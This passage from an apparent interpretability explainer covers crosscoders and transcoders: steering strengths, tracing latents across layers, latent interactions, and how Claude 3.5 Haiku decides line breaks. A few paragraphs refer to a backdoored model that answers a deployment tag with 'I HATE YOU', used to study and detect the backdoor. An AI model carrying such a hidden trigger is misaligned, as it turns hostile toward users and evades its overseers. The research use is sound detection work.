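| All five points | 2.1, at a multiple of 0.5 | 2.3, at a multiple of 2 |
| Gradient descent | 2.2 | 2.1 |

For the tag latent, a multiple of 2 was best at each of the four points where a single edit worked. When the sprint edited all points together, the best multiple was 0.5, and four edits of 0.5 add up to 2. Double counting predicts this if the layers mostly relay the tag's vector. The colon latent fits this prediction less well, since its best multiple for a single edit ranged from 4 to 32 across points.

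Multiples this large suggest that the decoder vectors are incomplete. If a vector captured the model's whole representation of the feature at that point, a multiple of 1 would be enough to remove it. Ameisen and colleagues also often have to set latents to negative values instead of zero, and they suspect that their edits capture only part of the mechanism. Other latents or the reconstruction error may contain the rest.

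Gradient descent was the least sensitive to its settings, but it was slow, and more steps made the results worse. The sprint's explanation is that the search may find unnatural changes that fool the encoder, much like adversarial examples. Gradient descent also did badly at steering. With a latent that normally fires outside the "I HATE YOU" text forced on, it gave particularly incoherent stories, while edits at a single point gave the most coherent ones.

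### Crediting a latent many layers back

Tracing, unlike steering, works backward from an active latent to the earlier latents that made it active. In the "hop back" example from Lindsey and colleagues, latent $i$ reads layer 10 and latent $j$ reads layer 1. If $j$ has an activation of 2, and its decoder vector at layer 10 has a dot product of 0.4 with the encoder vector of $i$, then $j$ contributes 0.8 to the input of $i$. One can attribute this contribution directly to what $j$ read at layer 1.

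With one SAE per layer, the same attribution has to pass through nine steps. If the latents at each step account for 90% of the signal at the next, the whole chain accounts for only $0.9^9 \approx 39\%$. If the dictionary at one layer has no latent for the feature, the trace stops at that layer.

Barez and colleagues describe the shortcut as a feature jumping across identity operations, meaning layers that leave it unchanged. This is accurate when the layers in between only relay the feature, but when they do more, the direct link can misstate what the model did, as Lindsey and colleagues warned. For example, the weakly causal "France" latent from earlier has a component of 0.37 along the cooking direction at layer 6. A cooking latent that reads layer 6 along that direction would receive a credit of 0.37 from "France" whenever both fire, even if the model had computed the topic from other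 words. Ablating "France" at layer 2 and checking whether the cooking signal falls would reveal the mistake.

In an acausal crosscoder, the calculation doesn't give a direction of influence at all. Both latents read every layer, so the contribution of $j$ to $i$ becomes

$$f_j(x) \sum_\ell W^{\ell}_{enc,i} \cdot W^{\ell}_{dec,j}.$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ gives an equally valid number for the contribution of $i$ to $j$, and the design does not order the two latents. Because of look-ahead, $i$ may have helped produce the later-layer activations that $j$ read.

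Following a chain of separate dictionaries is slower, but it can show changes that are hidden in a single latent. Kaneko and colleagues link latents in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Large and join the links into chains. A latent for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" keeps one clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, so skipping the layers in between would lose little. In other chains, a latent for speech splits into content and attribution, and a latent for local syntax gradually loses its successor. A direct link from the first layer to the last would leave out the split.

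### Tracing how Claude decides to break a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text wrapped at a fixed width. They state that all the latents in the paper's main text come from a weakly causal crosscoder with 10 million latents.

They traced a newline prediction back through these latents. Some represent the number of characters so far in the current line, and others the width of the previous line. Together these activate latents for the number of characters left in the line, which combine with latents for the planned next word to predict a newline. They had first tried to find the mechanism with probes and edits alone and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

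Ten of the latents respond to overlapping ranges of the character count. Gurnee and colleagues found that the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie close to a curve in a six-dimensional subspace, and the ten latents mark out sections of this curve. Their causal tests edit the subspace instead of individual latents. Removing it at one early layer did substantial harm only where the next token was a newline. In a finer test, they changed the apparent character count at three adjacent early layers by computing

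$$a_{patched} = a_{original} - \mu_{original} + \mu_c,$$

where $\mu_{original}$ is the average activation at the true count and $\mu_c$ the average at a chosen count $c$. This changed whether the model broke the line. If $a_{original}$ comes from the unedited run at each layer, as the notation suggests, the test is a replacement and the three edits don't add up.

These edits are good evidence that the model uses the character count. They don't test each link that the crosscoder drew between latents.

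### Latents that act together

Ablating or tracing one latent at a time works best when latents contribute independently. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* measures how much latents interact in acausal crosscoders, mainly on TinyStories Instruct 33M. It builds on compact proofs, which guarantee something about a model's performance and take less computation to check than running the model on all the data. A good explanation of the model should allow a shorter proof or a tighter guarantee. If each latent affected the next layer separately, a proof could add up these effects. When latents interact, the sum has an error, and the paper measures interaction by a bound on that error.

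For each token and each MLP neuron, it finds the dominant latent, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input in absolute size. The interaction of another latent $j$ with it is

$$\frac{\|W_{out,k}\|}{N}\, \left|f_j\; w_k \cdot d_j\right|,$$

where $w_k$ holds the input weights of neuron $k$, $d_j$ is the decoder vector of $j$ at the MLP's input, $\|W_{out,k}\|$ is the length of the neuron's output weights, and $N$ adjusts for the scale of the residual stream.

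In standard crosscoders, the dominant latent supplied on average only 30% of the total absolute input to a neuron. Keeping just the dominant latent at each neuron of the second MLP preserved 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovers. Training with a penalty on all the other latents' contributions raised this share to 63%. A penalty five times as strong concentrated the input further but halved the performance of the full reconstruction.

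The measure counts some contributions that don't interact. Suppose two latents contribute 0.7 and 0.5 to a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1. The output is 0.2, and removing either latent reduces it to zero, so separate ablations would attribute the whole output to each latent. With a bias of 0, the output is 1.2 and the contributions add. The measure gives the same value in both cases, so the 30% figure doesn't mean that the other 70% of the input is lost to interactions. A more exact method, which takes far more compute and separates the effects of single latents from those of pairs, gave qualitatively similar ablation results.

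The reconstruction was also much worse at the last MLP than at the first. With all latents kept, it recovered over 90% of what the model loses when the first MLP is zeroed, but only 13% for the last. Ablating latents late in the model may therefore miss most of what the MLP does there. The paper's analysis also didn't yield a useful guarantee for a whole model, and its explicit measure covers only MLPs.

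Measuring how strongly latents interact may have a practical use. In a model trained to respond to a deployment tag with "I HATE YOU", latents interacted more strongly on the tag and on the "H" tokens than on most other tokens. The crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour.

### Why circuit tracing adopted the CLT

Ameisen and colleagues chose a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) mainly because it gives shorter explanations. In one example, paths from the input to the output averaged 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Linear links through MLPs were another reason, though single-layer transcoders provide those too.

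For the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, while the CLT needed only latents at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues think such chains arise because the residual stream grows with depth, so a model has to keep amplifying old information for later layers to detect it.

The shorter path also omits an interaction that appears with separate transcoders, where Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. If the original model works that way, the CLT's explanation is unfaithful to it.

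Editing latents can catch some of these errors. Across 20 prompts, the influence that the CLT assigned to one latent over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first in the original model. But such tests are partly circular. If latent A feeds B directly and B feeds C, then with attention patterns frozen, editing A is almost certain to change B, because the test uses the same weights as the explanation. The informative result is whether C also changes.

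### Using an edit to test a profile

Edits can also test a latent's decoder-norm profile. Suppose the norm peaks at 1 at layer 8 and is 0.1 at layer 3. On tokens where the latent fires, a researcher can subtract its contribution at layer 8 and record how much the model's predictions change, then do the same at layer 3 in a separate run so that no effect is counted twice.

A large effect at layer 8 and almost none at layer 3 would support the profile. A large effect at both layers has at least two explanations. Layers 4 to 8 may amplify a weak signal that starts at layer 3, in which case the low norm marks the feature's origin. Or the vector at layer 3 may represent another property that the model needs, as with "France" and cooking. To tell these apart, one can remove the same direction on tokens where it is present but the latent is inactive. If predictions get worse there too, the direction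 probably has another use.

If the latent's decoder norm at layer 3 is exactly zero, subtracting its decoder vector there has no effect, so it can't serve as a test. One can instead subtract the least-squares vector described earlier, which is fitted to what the other latents leave unexplained at layer 3. Steering is a poor substitute for removal in this test. Adding a vector at layer 3 may have a large effect even if the model never writes that direction there, because later layers can read it.

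Layers also differ in how much any edit to them affects the output. An early change passes through more of the model, which may magnify or repair it, and a change after the last attention layer can't reach later tokens. A second latent with the opposite profile, peaking at layer 3 and nearly absent at layer 8, provides a control. If both profiles are right and neither feature starts as a weak signal, removing the first latent should have a larger effect at layer 8, and removing the second should have a larger effect at layer 3. A general difference in sensitivity between the two layers would tend to make both removals have a larger effect at the same layer.
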